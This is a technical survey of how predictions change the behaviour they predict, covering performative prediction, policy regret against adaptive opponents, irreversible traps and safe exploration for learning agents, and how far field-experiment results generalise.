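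Take a simplified economy in which workers and employers agree on wages in advance, expecting inflation of 2 percent. When inflation unexpectedly reaches 4 percent, prices rise faster than wages, so hiring becomes more profitable and unemployment falls from 5 percent to 4. In general,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

A government that looks only at past inflation and unemployment might conclude that it can cut unemployment from 5 percent to 4 percent and keep it there by running inflation at 4 percent every year. The policy works for the first year. Then workers and employers start to expect 4 percent inflation and allow for it in the next wage agreements. Unemployment returns to 5 percent, and the country is left with higher inflation.

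A one-year trial would have made this policy look like a success. The benefit came from surprising people, so it would have shrunk with each repetition. But the equation itself never changed, and a government that had recorded people's expectations as well as inflation could have predicted the whole sequence from past data. Lucas's critique therefore led economists to model what people want and how they decide, in order to find more stable relationships underlying the ones they had been using.

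The accuracy of such models depends on their assumptions about people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe models in which everyone is perfectly rational and knows exactly how an institution will judge them. These models predict sharp jumps in behavior that often don't match what people do. Some conclusions are also fragile. In one such model, repeated updating reaches a stable point if everyone games the system, but no stable point exists if some people don't.

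People also react to measurements. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) give the example of a family that buys more books after learning that a university's admissions model counts the books in an applicant's home. The number of books then becomes a worse guide to how well the applicant will do. *Campbell's law*, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that pressure on an indicator can also damage the activity it was meant to track. A school under pressure to raise test scores may drill pupils on test questions and teach them less of everything else.

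Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a prediction can fail even when nobody is deliberately gaming it. For example, drivers can jam a road by following a navigation app's advice to take it, and investors can make a published pattern in share prices disappear by trading on it.

### Retraining as trial and error

Companies that use machine learning to predict people's behavior often *retrain* their models on newer data. Retraining is a form of trial and error, since each model affects the population and the next is trained on the resulting data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) shows when retraining eventually stops changing the model.

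In their notation, θ stands for a model's adjustable settings. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the distribution of data after people have responded to the model with those settings. For a lender, the data might include applicants' incomes and whether they repaid. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a single record *z*.

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that it brings about:

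θ<sub>stable</sub> = arg min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>z∼D(θ<sub>stable</sub>)</sub> ℓ(z; θ)

Here E is an average over the data, and arg min picks out the settings that make this average smallest. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each candidate faces the data that it would itself bring about:

θ<sub>optimal</sub> = arg min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>z∼D(θ)</sub> ℓ(z; θ)

A lender can use the data it already has to check whether a model is stable. Checking whether the model is optimal is much harder, because those data do not show how people would have responded to other models.

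The two can differ considerably. In a version of the paper's coin-tossing example, a lender rates two equally large groups of borrowers on their risk of paying late. 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B would pay late if the lender rated everyone's risk at 50 percent. But the lender charges borrowers more if it rates them as riskier, which makes them more likely to pay late, and charges them less if it rates them as safer. For every 10 percentage points a rating is above or below 50 percent, the share of borrowers who pay late moves 3 points in the same direction.

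Suppose the lender starts with ratings of 60 percent for group A and 40 percent for group B, and retrains on the results. Group A's rating rises to 63 percent, then 63.9, and settles at 64.3, while group B's settles at 35.7. These ratings are stable and match the share of each group that pays late. Ratings of 75 and 25 percent would be wrong, since 67.5 percent of group A and 32.5 percent of group B would then pay late, but they give the lowest average squared error, 0.225 compared with 0.230 for the stable ratings. The error is lower because more people in group A pay late and fewer in group B do, which makes individual borrowers easier to predict.

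Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The three constants have the following meanings.

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the population. When two models differ by a distance *d*, the data they bring about differ by at most ε × *d*. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance that the records in one would have to move to match the other.
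- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around the best model. If γ is large, even a small departure from the best model is costly, so a given disturbance in the data moves the best model less.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model's settings change. If β is large, a small shift in the data can pull strongly on the model.

Moving the model by one unit therefore moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ and shifts the best model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, every round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable one. After *t* rounds, its distance from the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)<sup>t</sup> times the initial distance.

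In the car park example, with squared error as the loss, the threshold γ/β is 1. The forecasts converge under the mild reaction, which has a sensitivity of 0.5, but not under the strong one, which has a sensitivity of 1.5. Above the threshold, retraining may still converge in some systems, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Convergence can also take too long to be useful. If εβ/γ is 0.5, the distance falls below 1 percent of its starting value in 7 rounds, but if it is 0.9, this takes 44 rounds. A navigation company might see a new traffic pattern within hours, but a lender that has to wait a year to find out who repaid could need 44 years. For most of that time, it would be using a model it knew was wrong.

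Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe research on how often to update a model. A company can release a new model after every observation, or gather many observations under one model before releasing the next. Frequent updates work well when people react weakly. When people react strongly, longer waits between releases bring the model to a stable point faster. This limits how far anyone can make up for a difficult target by running trials in quick succession.

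The theorem also assumes that D itself never changes, so that releasing the same model twice, years apart, would produce the same data. This is Holland's temporal stability applied to a whole population's reactions. The assumption rules out *stateful systems*, whose response depends on their history as well as on the latest action. It also leaves out events unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that real shifts are rarely due to the model alone, and adds a term for outside change whose weight can vary from one round to the next. If defaults rise after a lender releases a new model, the cause may be the model, a recession, or both, and the lender needs to separate their effects to decide what to correct next.

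### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to make predictions succeed. *Learning* means finding out what a population is like at present and fitting a model to it. *Steering* means changing the population so that the model does better. If the current data come from an old model φ, the loss of a new model θ is

Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

where Risk is the average loss of a model on a given set of data. A company can reduce the first term by learning. The term in brackets is the change in loss that comes from people's reaction to the new model, and a company can reduce it only by steering. The lender in the example above was steering when it rated group A at 75 percent.

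An actor needs power to steer a system. A small investor has to accept the market price, while a dominant seller can set it. Morgenstern noticed that a single authoritative forecast affects the economy more than any one of several competing forecasts does. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause through its available actions. In a simple model, a monopolist has the most power and two firms offering identical services have none, since each firm's customers can leave for the other.

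They also roughly estimate this power for Google Search. In online experiments, consistently ranking the top result lower changed the traffic to it by as much as 66 percent. If a shopping site gets 80 percent of its search visitors from Google, and 70 percent of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, Google could influence about 30 percent of the site's search traffic, allowing for a smaller effect in second place. The 66 percent was measured, but the 80 and 70 percent are assumptions chosen for illustration.

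A powerful actor needs to know less about a population than a weak one does, because it can change people's behavior to suit its model and a weak actor cannot. However, a weak actor's trials barely disturb the population, so their results stay valid for longer, but the actor runs into difficulty when it tries to use those results on a larger scale.

Suppose a navigation company tests a new route on 100 drivers, and each saves five minutes. When it recommends the same route to 5,000 drivers, the road jams. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyze this kind of problem in *Performative Learning Theory*. In the worst case they consider, people in the test sample make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them fail. The paper proves limits on how large the resulting error can be, using the share of the sample that changed behavior because of the predictions.

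Rodemann and colleagues illustrate these limits with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. In their example, job centers use a model to predict who will be unemployed for a long time, and send those people to training programs. If the training works, people the model rated as high-risk find jobs sooner. As job centers send more people for training, the guaranteed upper bound on the model's error in the wider population gets looser. Rodemann and colleagues see this as a basic trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. Their results concern the worst case, though, and the actual error could be much smaller. They also found that retraining on a sample that has already reacted can improve the guarantee.

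The people under study can steer as well. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem about users who agree to plant a signal in their data, such as a hidden watermark in their videos, together with a label they want the platform's model to learn. If the group makes up a share α of all users and the signal occurs in a share ξ of ordinary data, the platform's model will give the desired label to content carrying the signal with probability at least

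1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

If 1 percent of users take part and the signal otherwise appears in one item in 100,000, this is 99.9 percent. The theorem assumes that the platform learns the best possible classifier from all the data it collects, so a better learning algorithm would not protect it. Checking where the data came from might.

### How much researchers have measured

Evidence for particular reactions is fairly easy to find. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, cites medical research showing that expectations about whether patients will survive resuscitation can affect whether they do. A pessimistic prediction may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient's death then makes the prediction look accurate. A prediction can also help prevent the outcome it predicts, as when a hospital gives extra care to patients who a model predicts will be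 readmitted. If the care works, a model retrained on the results may wrongly rate such patients as low-risk.

Evidence about how whole populations respond to a range of models is much scarcer. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by releasing different models in the real world. Such a study would cover only the models the researchers tried, and could be slow, expensive or unethical. Most experiments in the field instead start from a real dataset and add a formula for how people react. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, combined real credit records with simulated applicants who altered their finances to look safer.

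Fybish and Susnjak likewise found that researchers had demonstrated many of the proposed solutions only on theoretical models or synthetic data. The convergence theorem is proven, but nobody has measured ε for a real system such as a national electorate, and it is unclear how many real systems fall below the threshold. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that repeated retraining is practical only when data are easy to collect, which usually means they come from a simulation. Researchers who already have a good enough simulation of how people react have less need to experiment on the people themselves.

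### Learning from systems that react

Even so, an experimenter can often learn how people react, sometimes without a new trial. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when records of past predictions are enough. Suppose a lender has always used one formula, so that applicants with the same finances got the same rating. The lender then cannot use its records to separate the effect of the rating from the effect of the finances. In the paper's model, if the lender ignores this problem and switches to a new formula, it faces an extra error that grows with the square of the difference between the two formulas' ratings.

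The lender can separate the two effects if its ratings contained some randomness, because similar applicants then received different ratings by chance. Coarse ratings also help. If the lender sorts applicants only into "safe" and "risky", those just above and just below the line are nearly alike but get different treatment. The lender can also separate the effects when its formula is much more complicated than the real relationship between finances and repayment. All three methods require a record of the predictions. They also assume that the prediction made about one person does not affect what happens to another, so they would not work for the crowded road.

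An experimenter who already knows what form people's reaction will take can learn even more from old data. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) shows that, for certain kinds of reaction, a learner can use data collected before any model is released to find a model that will do well after people respond to it. For example, if a bank knows how much applicants can inflate their reported income, it can allow for this in advance.

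An experimenter who doesn't know how the population will react has to try different models, but each trial can also provide information about untried ones. After releasing one model, a company can calculate how well any other model would have done on the resulting data. If it knows an upper limit on how strongly the population reacts to a change of model, it can also work out how far that result could be from the other model's performance if released, and may be able to rule out bad models without releasing them.

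Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a search method that uses this idea and guarantees a limit on how far the models it releases fall short of the best one on average. More complicated problems need much longer searches. Halving that limit takes about 8 times as many rounds when the models differ in one important respect, and about 4,000 times as many when they differ in ten. The guarantee assumes that people respond to each new model as though they had never encountered the earlier ones.

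## Learning when past actions cannot be undone

People often remember earlier trials, and some act on the memory for years. Learning theorists have proved that no method of learning by trial and error succeeds against every target with an unlimited memory, but that some methods succeed if the target gradually forgets.

### Two doors and two kinds of regret

*Online learning* is the branch of learning theory about learning while acting. Its standard model is a game of T rounds. In each round, a player chooses an action and receives a payoff set by an opponent, which might be a rival, a market or the weather. *Regret* is the gap between the player's total payoff and the total from the best single action played in every round. Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

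Let u<sub>t</sub>(a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>t</sub>) be the payoff in round *t*, which may depend on every action so far. Ordinary regret is

max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> u<sub>t</sub>(a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>t−1</sub>, a) − Σ<sub>t</sub> u<sub>t</sub>(a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>t</sub>)

The first sum changes the action in each round but leaves the earlier actions as they were. That does no harm if the opponent's moves don't depend on the player's past actions. For example, a commuter can work out from rainfall records how a year of always carrying an umbrella would have gone, because umbrellas don't affect the rain.

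The formula gives a misleading result when the opponent reacts. Suppose a player chooses between a red door and a blue door once a day for 101 days. The first day pays nothing. If the player begins with blue, both doors pay 1 every day from then on. If the player begins with red, neither door ever pays. A player who begins with red misses out on the 100 that beginning with blue would have earned, but has an ordinary regret of zero because the other door would also have paid nothing on each day.

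Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed *policy regret* to capture this loss. It compares the player's total with what the best single action would have earned if the player had taken it from the start, counting the opponent's reactions:

max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> u<sub>t</sub>(a, …, a) − Σ<sub>t</sub> u<sub>t</sub>(a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>t</sub>)

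For the player who began with red, policy regret is 100 after 101 days and 1,000 after 1,001. (If the player chooses at random, both formulas use expected payoffs.)

Sometimes no player can do well on both measures. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a player whose last two actions were the same gets 0.5 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. A player whose last two actions differed gets nothing. Always repeating the same action earns 0.5 per round, and no strategy does better in the long run, because a payoff of 0 follows every payoff of 1. This player's ordinary regret is still 0.5 per round, because it is calculated as if the player could switch in every round without changing the history of repeated actions. A player can keep ordinary regret low in this game only by earning almost nothing.

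### Opponents that remember and opponents that forget

Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no player can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory. Their proof generalizes the two-door game. If there are *k* actions, any method must choose at least one of them as its first action with a probability of 1/k or more. Some possible opponent gives no reward in any later round if the player starts with that action, and a reward of 1 in every later round if the player starts with any other. Over T rounds, the player's expected loss is then at least (T − 1)/k. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the player has to choose the first action before seeing any evidence about the opponent.

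The same paper shows that learning is possible if the opponent is *m-memory-bounded*, meaning that its response depends only on the player's current action and the *m* actions before it. The player repeats each action in a block. Suppose a licensing official remembers an applicant's last three letters, and the applicant sends 30 letters in one style, then 30 in another. Only the first three replies in each block still reflect the previous style. The other 27 show how the official treats someone who has always written that way. But each block counts as a single trial, so 3,000 letters provide only 100 trials.

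If an algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), running it in blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than *m*, gives a policy regret of at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the regret from learning from only T/τ blocks. The second covers the rounds in which the opponent still remembers the previous block, and the third covers an unfinished block at the end. Longer blocks raise the first term and lower the second. With the block length that best balances them, an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows as T<sup>q</sup> has policy regret that grows as T<sup>1/(2−q)</sup>. For a choice among a fixed number of actions, *q* is ½, so policy regret grows as T<sup>2/3</sup>. Halving the average policy regret then takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for ordinary regret.

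The constants in the guarantee matter too. With two actions and an opponent that remembers 11 rounds, the paper's guarantee brings the average loss down to 0.1 only after about 17 million rounds. A player who knew how long the opponent's memory was and chose the blocks to suit it would need about 700,000 rounds. These are worst-case figures, and most opponents would be easier.

Even so, *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proved that no algorithm can improve on the T<sup>2/3</sup> rate by more than logarithmic factors. In its model, the player pays a fee for every change of action, which is equivalent to facing an opponent with a memory of one round. The payoffs of all the actions drift up and down together, and one action is always slightly better than the rest. A player who stays with one action can't tell whether it is the good one or whether everything has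 improved, so the player has to keep switching and paying the fee. If the player could also see the payoffs of the actions not taken, which are Holland's counterfactuals, regret would grow only as √T. Ignoring constants, getting the average loss down to 1 percent takes 10,000 rounds with that information and a million without it.

Stronger assumptions about the opponent can restore the faster rate. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) achieves a policy regret of about √T against opponents with bounded memory. The opponent must follow a fixed rule, and small changes in the player's behavior must cause only small changes in the opponent's response. The player's observations must also reveal enough about the hidden state of the game. The method keeps the same policy until the data contradict the model behind it, and it extends to opponents whose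 memory is unlimited in length but fades at a steady rate.

A short memory alone may not be enough for the effects of past actions to fade. An official who refuses every application that follows a refusal needs to remember only one decision, yet after a single refusal will reject every later application. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that players can carry old information forward in this way, through their own recent actions, and that this can make sublinear regret impossible even when memory lasts one round.

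Liu and colleagues therefore use a condition under which the influence of older events fades exponentially. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the probability of any response may differ between them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ<sup>L+1</sup>), where γ is below 1. If γ is 0.5, histories that agree on the last 9 rounds give response probabilities within 0.1 percent of each other. If γ is 0.9, the histories must agree on the last 65 rounds to guarantee the same closeness. The condition rules out the unforgiving official, because a response that is possible after one history must remain possible after every other. Liu and colleagues prove that sublinear regret requires some imperfection in the opponents' recall. Exponential fading is sufficient if the strategy used for comparison also has a fading memory and changes slowly, though the general method may take too much computation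 to be practical.

### Traps

The red door leads to a *trap*, a state from which the player can't reach options that were open earlier. When traps exist, an untried action might lead to lasting success or lasting failure, so neither ignoring it nor trying it is safe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

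*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) introduced a weaker standard, which requires only that an agent eventually act as well as it can from its current situation, regardless of earlier losses. An agent stuck in a trap meets this standard, since every action there is equally bad.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that even this weak standard is dangerous. Their theorem covers agents that meet the standard in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including environments that never restart. It also assumes that the real environment offers no way to stay close to the maximum reward forever. With probability 1, such an agent will eventually be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it no longer has any real opportunity to cause its own destruction.

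To see why, suppose the agent gives up on some course of action after ten attempts. It has to allow for an environment that has matched the real one so far but grants maximum reward forever after the eleventh attempt. To do well there, the agent must try an eleventh time. The same reasoning applies to the twelfth attempt and every later one. The agent therefore keeps trying everything, including whatever might destroy it, and if each such attempt carries at least some fixed chance of destruction, the agent is eventually destroyed.

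A *Bayesian* agent, which assigns probabilities to the possible environments and maximizes its expected reward, can avoid this outcome by giving up on unlikely possibilities. In an example from the same paper, a safe action always pays 0.5. A second action pays nothing until an unknown date and 1 every time after that, but there is an even chance that the date never comes. At the start, there is a 25 percent chance that the second action already pays. If each step's reward counts 10 percent less than the one before, testing the second action once raises the value of the agent's prospects from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a test at step 100 fails, the chance that the action will ever pay falls to 1 in 103. Another test would lower the value of the agent's prospects to 0.455 at most, so it never tests again, even if the action would start paying at step 1,000.

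It is often sensible not to test an action that cannot be undone. A child who wonders whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough is right not to try. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the same dilemma for a learning agent, which either gets caught in a trap or fails to be asymptotically optimal. It notes that sublinear regret becomes possible again if the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

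### How small risks add up

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures success by the chance of getting through every round without an irreparable mistake. That chance is the product of the chances for each round. If each trial carries an independent 1 percent risk of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* trials is 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which is 90 percent for 10 trials, 37 percent for 100 and 5 percent for 300. For a 95 percent chance of surviving 300 trials, the risk per trial would have to be about 1 in 5,850.

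Independence is a strong assumption. The 1 percent might instead reflect doubt about whether an authority bans applicants for a certain kind of letter at all. In that case, if the first letter doesn't lead to a ban, the next 299 won't either, and the chance of sending all 300 without a ban is 99 percent. But if the authority is counting the letters, the risk rises with each one.

An experimenter may need only one success. If each trial has a 10 percent chance of permanently achieving the aim and a 1 percent chance of ruin, the probability that success comes before ruin is about 91 percent. If the chance of success is also 1 percent, that probability falls to 50 percent. A small risk of ruin per trial therefore matters most for plans that need many trials, such as those that look for small effects in noisy data.

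### Populations with a history

Most effects of past actions are less drastic than ruin. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extended the theory of performative prediction to stateful systems. In their framework, the population's data d<sub>t</sub> depend on its previous data as well as on the current model θ<sub>t</sub>:

d<sub>t</sub> = Tr(d<sub>t−1</sub>; θ<sub>t</sub>)

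The *transition map* Tr describes how the population moves from one state to the next. When a bank introduces a new lending rule, for example, applicants' responses depend on the finances they had arranged to suit the old one. Some groups hear about the new rule later than others, so the data may keep changing even if the bank doesn't change its model.

This dependence on history can prevent retraining from settling. In a version of the paper's example, a festival publishes an attendance forecast each year that simply repeats last year's figure. A thousand local people come every time, and the forecast attracts another 0.6 people for each person it predicts. Attendance starts at 1,000 and settles at 2,500, much as the car park forecasts settled when drivers reacted mildly. Now suppose that 60 percent of last year's visitors also come back, in addition to the people already counted. Attendance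 goes from 1,000 to 2,200, 3,640 and 5,368, and keeps growing by larger amounts each year. The threshold of 1 from the car park example no longer applies. When past attendance has as much influence as the forecast, both influences must be below 0.5 for attendance to settle.

Brown and colleagues also study delayed retraining, which keeps one model in place until the population's response has settled. The festival's forecasts would still keep rising under this method. If the festival repeats a forecast of 1,000, attendance settles at 4,000, and if it then repeats a forecast of 4,000, attendance settles at 8,500. With both influences at 0.4, delayed retraining and yearly updating both lead to 5,000. Brown and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, ordinary retraining needs fewer rounds to get close to a stable result, although delayed retraining may update the model less often.

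Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, removed every assumption about how history matters. They showed that if a company updates its models with a deterministic algorithm whose ordinary regret is sublinear, and the losses are bounded, then on average

(1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> E<sub>z∼D<sub>t</sub></sub> ℓ(z; θ<sub>t</sub>) ≤ min<sub>θ</sub> (1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> E<sub>z∼D<sub>t</sub></sub> ℓ(z; θ) + Regret<sub>T</sub>/T

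Here ℓ is the loss, and D<sub>t</sub> is the distribution of data in round *t*, which may depend in any way on all the models so far. The company's models therefore do about as well as any single model would have done on the same data. Many standard algorithms, including some forms of gradient descent, meet the regret requirement.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility result for unlimited memory, because both sides of the inequality use the data that the company's own models brought about. The guarantee concerns ordinary regret, and the player who began with the red door satisfies it. Similarly, a lender whose harsh early rules drove reliable borrowers to its competitors may predict the remaining applicants as well as anyone could, and never learn what it would have earned with gentler rules at the start. Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst cases, stable solutions have the highest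 loss.

### Forgiveness and prior knowledge

The impossibility theorem concerns guarantees against every possible opponent. For each player there is some opponent that punishes that player's likely first move forever, but real officials and customers rarely choose their policies to do this. A supplier that permanently refused to serve a customer because of one clumsy offer would usually lose money. The 2018 paper on repeated games shows that the conflict between the two kinds of regret disappears when both sides pursue their own interests with low-regret algorithms that are *stable*, meaning that changing the last few moves they saw would barely change what they do.

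Some opponents retaliate but then forgive. Liu and colleagues discuss the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their version, each player gets 0.6 per round when both cooperate and 0.2 when both defect. Players who minimize ordinary regret end up defecting. Under *tit-for-tat*, a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. Someone who defects once against this strategy can restore cooperation by cooperating through one round of retaliation, and so can learn a good deal about the opponent while losing little.

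Real institutions also forget, as staff leave and old files go unread. The number of separate trials possible then depends on how long the memory lasts compared with the time available. Researchers can run dozens of separate trials a year if the memory fades within a week, but only a few in a career if it takes a decade, although both memories count as bounded in the theorems.

Prior knowledge can make dangerous trials unnecessary. A player who already knows which door has the reward has nothing to test, and the agents in Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem come to harm because they can't rule out any computable environment in advance. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an alternative agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero.

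The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues proves a similar result for agents that never get a reset and may never meet the same situation twice. It assumes that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as good in similar ones, and that the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. The 2024 paper shows that if the policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent in the worst case must either ask for help constantly or face near-certain catastrophe.

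Learning from a mentor can also be slow. In the 2025 paper, the upper bound on regret grows as T<sup>(2n+1)/(2n+2)</sup>, where *T* is the number of rounds and *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the average regret per round that this bound allows takes 16 times as many rounds if *n* is 1, and about 4 million times as many if *n* is 10. The mentor must also know the target. A lawyer who has dealt with a licensing authority for twenty years can warn a newcomer which letters would lead to a ban, but can help much less with a plan that nobody has tried.

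## What field experiments in social science can and cannot show

A government can test an untried plan on a small scale first. Social scientists do this with *field experiments*, which randomly assign real schools, villages or job seekers to a program and compare them with others that go without it. They have now run enough of these experiments to show how far a result from one group of people applies to others.

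### The same songs, different hits

History normally runs once, so nobody can tell how much of a hit song's success was luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by running the same small music market eight times. Their website, Music Lab, let visitors listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Most of the 14,341 participants came from a website for teenagers. The software randomly assigned some of them to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went into one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

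Every world began with the same songs, no downloads and, because participants were assigned at random, a similar mix of people. This is about as close as anyone has come to rerunning a social history. But each world had different participants and nobody could take part twice, so no world was actually reset. The researchers could start from scratch eight times only because the market was small and they had built it.

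They measured unpredictability by comparing each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaging the differences. A song with 1 percent of the downloads in one world and 5 percent in another adds a difference of 4 percentage points. On average, songs' shares differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The differences grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity and so made the download counts harder to ignore. Knowing more about the songs or the listeners would not have removed this unpredictability, because the worlds had the same songs and similar listeners but still produced different hits.

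Some results were predictable. Songs that did well in the independent group usually did well elsewhere, the best songs never did very badly, and the worst never did extremely well. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Someone who had seen a few worlds could have predicted that the next one would have runaway hits and ruled out the weakest songs, but could not have said which of the better songs would become the hits. The overall patterns were similar when members of the team later recruited a very different group.

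*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants in which the researchers inverted the download counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs tended to recover. Real music markets also have advertising, critics and friends who share their opinions, and Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger there than on their website.

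### Whether a result travels

A program that raises school attendance in one district may do nothing in the next. Vivalt (2019), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, measured how often results differ, using 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development program, from bed nets to microfinance. In the median case, a prediction of whether a similar study would find a positive or a negative effect was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The typical error in predicting the size of the effect was more than twice the average effect. The version published in 2020 gave 61 percent instead of 67, according to *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design.

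Small samples explain little of this, since sampling error accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation between results. Vivalt's model treats the true effect in each place as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The share of places where the effect has the same sign as the average is then

Φ(|μ|/τ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. If the average gain is 0.1 and τ is 0.2, the program helps in about 69 percent of places and does harm in the other 31 percent. Trials in a thousand more places would pin down the average almost exactly, but the next place would still have a 31 percent chance of being one where the program does harm. To predict better than that, researchers have to find out what distinguishes the places where it works.

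Vivalt tried to do this by choosing, for each program and outcome, the one study characteristic that best explained the differences. Across 36 results on how conditional cash transfers (payments to families who meet conditions such as sending their children to school) affect enrollment, the unexplained variance of the true effects fell only from 0.0010 to 0.0008. Across five results on how deworming affects children's weight for their height, it fell from 0.0189 to 0.0053, but with so few results, some characteristic is likely to fit well by chance. Vivalt is more optimistic in the abstract of the published paper (2020), writing that study characteristics can appreciably reduce the unexplained differences.

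A few results hold across different settings. At least 90 percent of the time, Vivalt could predict the direction of the effect of bed nets on malaria, conditional cash transfers on enrollment, and text-message reminders on attendance. For most outcomes of microfinance and financial literacy training, predictions were only slightly better than chance. This may be because a net stops mosquitoes in much the same way everywhere, while the value of a small loan depends on what the borrower can do with it locally.

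A result sometimes seems not to hold elsewhere because the original estimate was too high. *Generalisability* describes how DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared trials of nudges, which are small changes in how an organization presents a choice. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by 1.4 points in 126 trials run by two American "nudge units", which test such changes in practice. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70 percent of the difference to journals' preference for striking results, compounded by trials with too few people.

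### Who runs the program

Results can also change when a different organization runs the program. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a government could match a charity's results with contract teachers, who work for a fixed term at well below civil service pay. The researchers randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups of 64. One group carried on as before. In the second, each school got a contract teacher through the education ministry, and in the third, each got one through World Vision, an international charity. The teachers' contracts were the same in both programs. After 17 months, pupils in the World Vision group scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than pupils in the comparison schools. The gain in the ministry group was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

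These figures are adjusted for test scores before the program, which happened to be higher in the ministry's schools. Without the adjustment, the gains are 0.15 for the charity and 0.12 for the ministry, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.26 standard deviations or more, so even the charity's gain is a rough estimate.

If the gap is real, it probably had more to do with politics than with teaching. In October 2010, four months into the trial, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide without waiting for the results. The teachers' union sued and later organized a national strike. In September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent civil servants, and the researchers tested the pupils the following month.

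A fixed-term contract gives a teacher an extra reason to work hard only if she believes renewal depends on her performance. The union's deal did not cover the teachers in the trial, but 38 percent of those in the ministry's program thought the union had represented their interests, compared with 15 percent of those in the charity's. The ministry also paid its teachers about a month later, on average, than the charity did.

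Bold and colleagues estimate that the political backlash accounts for roughly half of the gap, though this estimate rests on correlations. If they are right, an ordinary pilot would have missed the problem, because a few dozen contract teachers would not have provoked a national strike. The researchers could see the backlash only because the ministry expanded the program during their trial.

The trial also tested several versions of the program. The ministry's best results came from combining higher pay and central hiring with training for the school committees that supervised the teachers. Pupils in those schools scored 0.53 standard deviations above the comparison group, but only four schools tried this version. The national program left out the training, so it most resembled a version that had no detectable benefit in the trial. Even a successful experiment may therefore be of little help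 in predicting what a government will do, since officials can choose a different version for reasons unrelated to the results.

### Gains and losses outside the program

A program's effects can also change with its size even when nobody objects to it. Suppose 200 people are looking for work and employers have 100 vacancies. A counselor coaches half of them, and 60 of those coached find jobs, compared with 40 of the others. A trial comparing the two groups would show a gain of 20 percentage points. But if the counselor coached all 200, they would still be competing for 100 jobs, and the gain would disappear.

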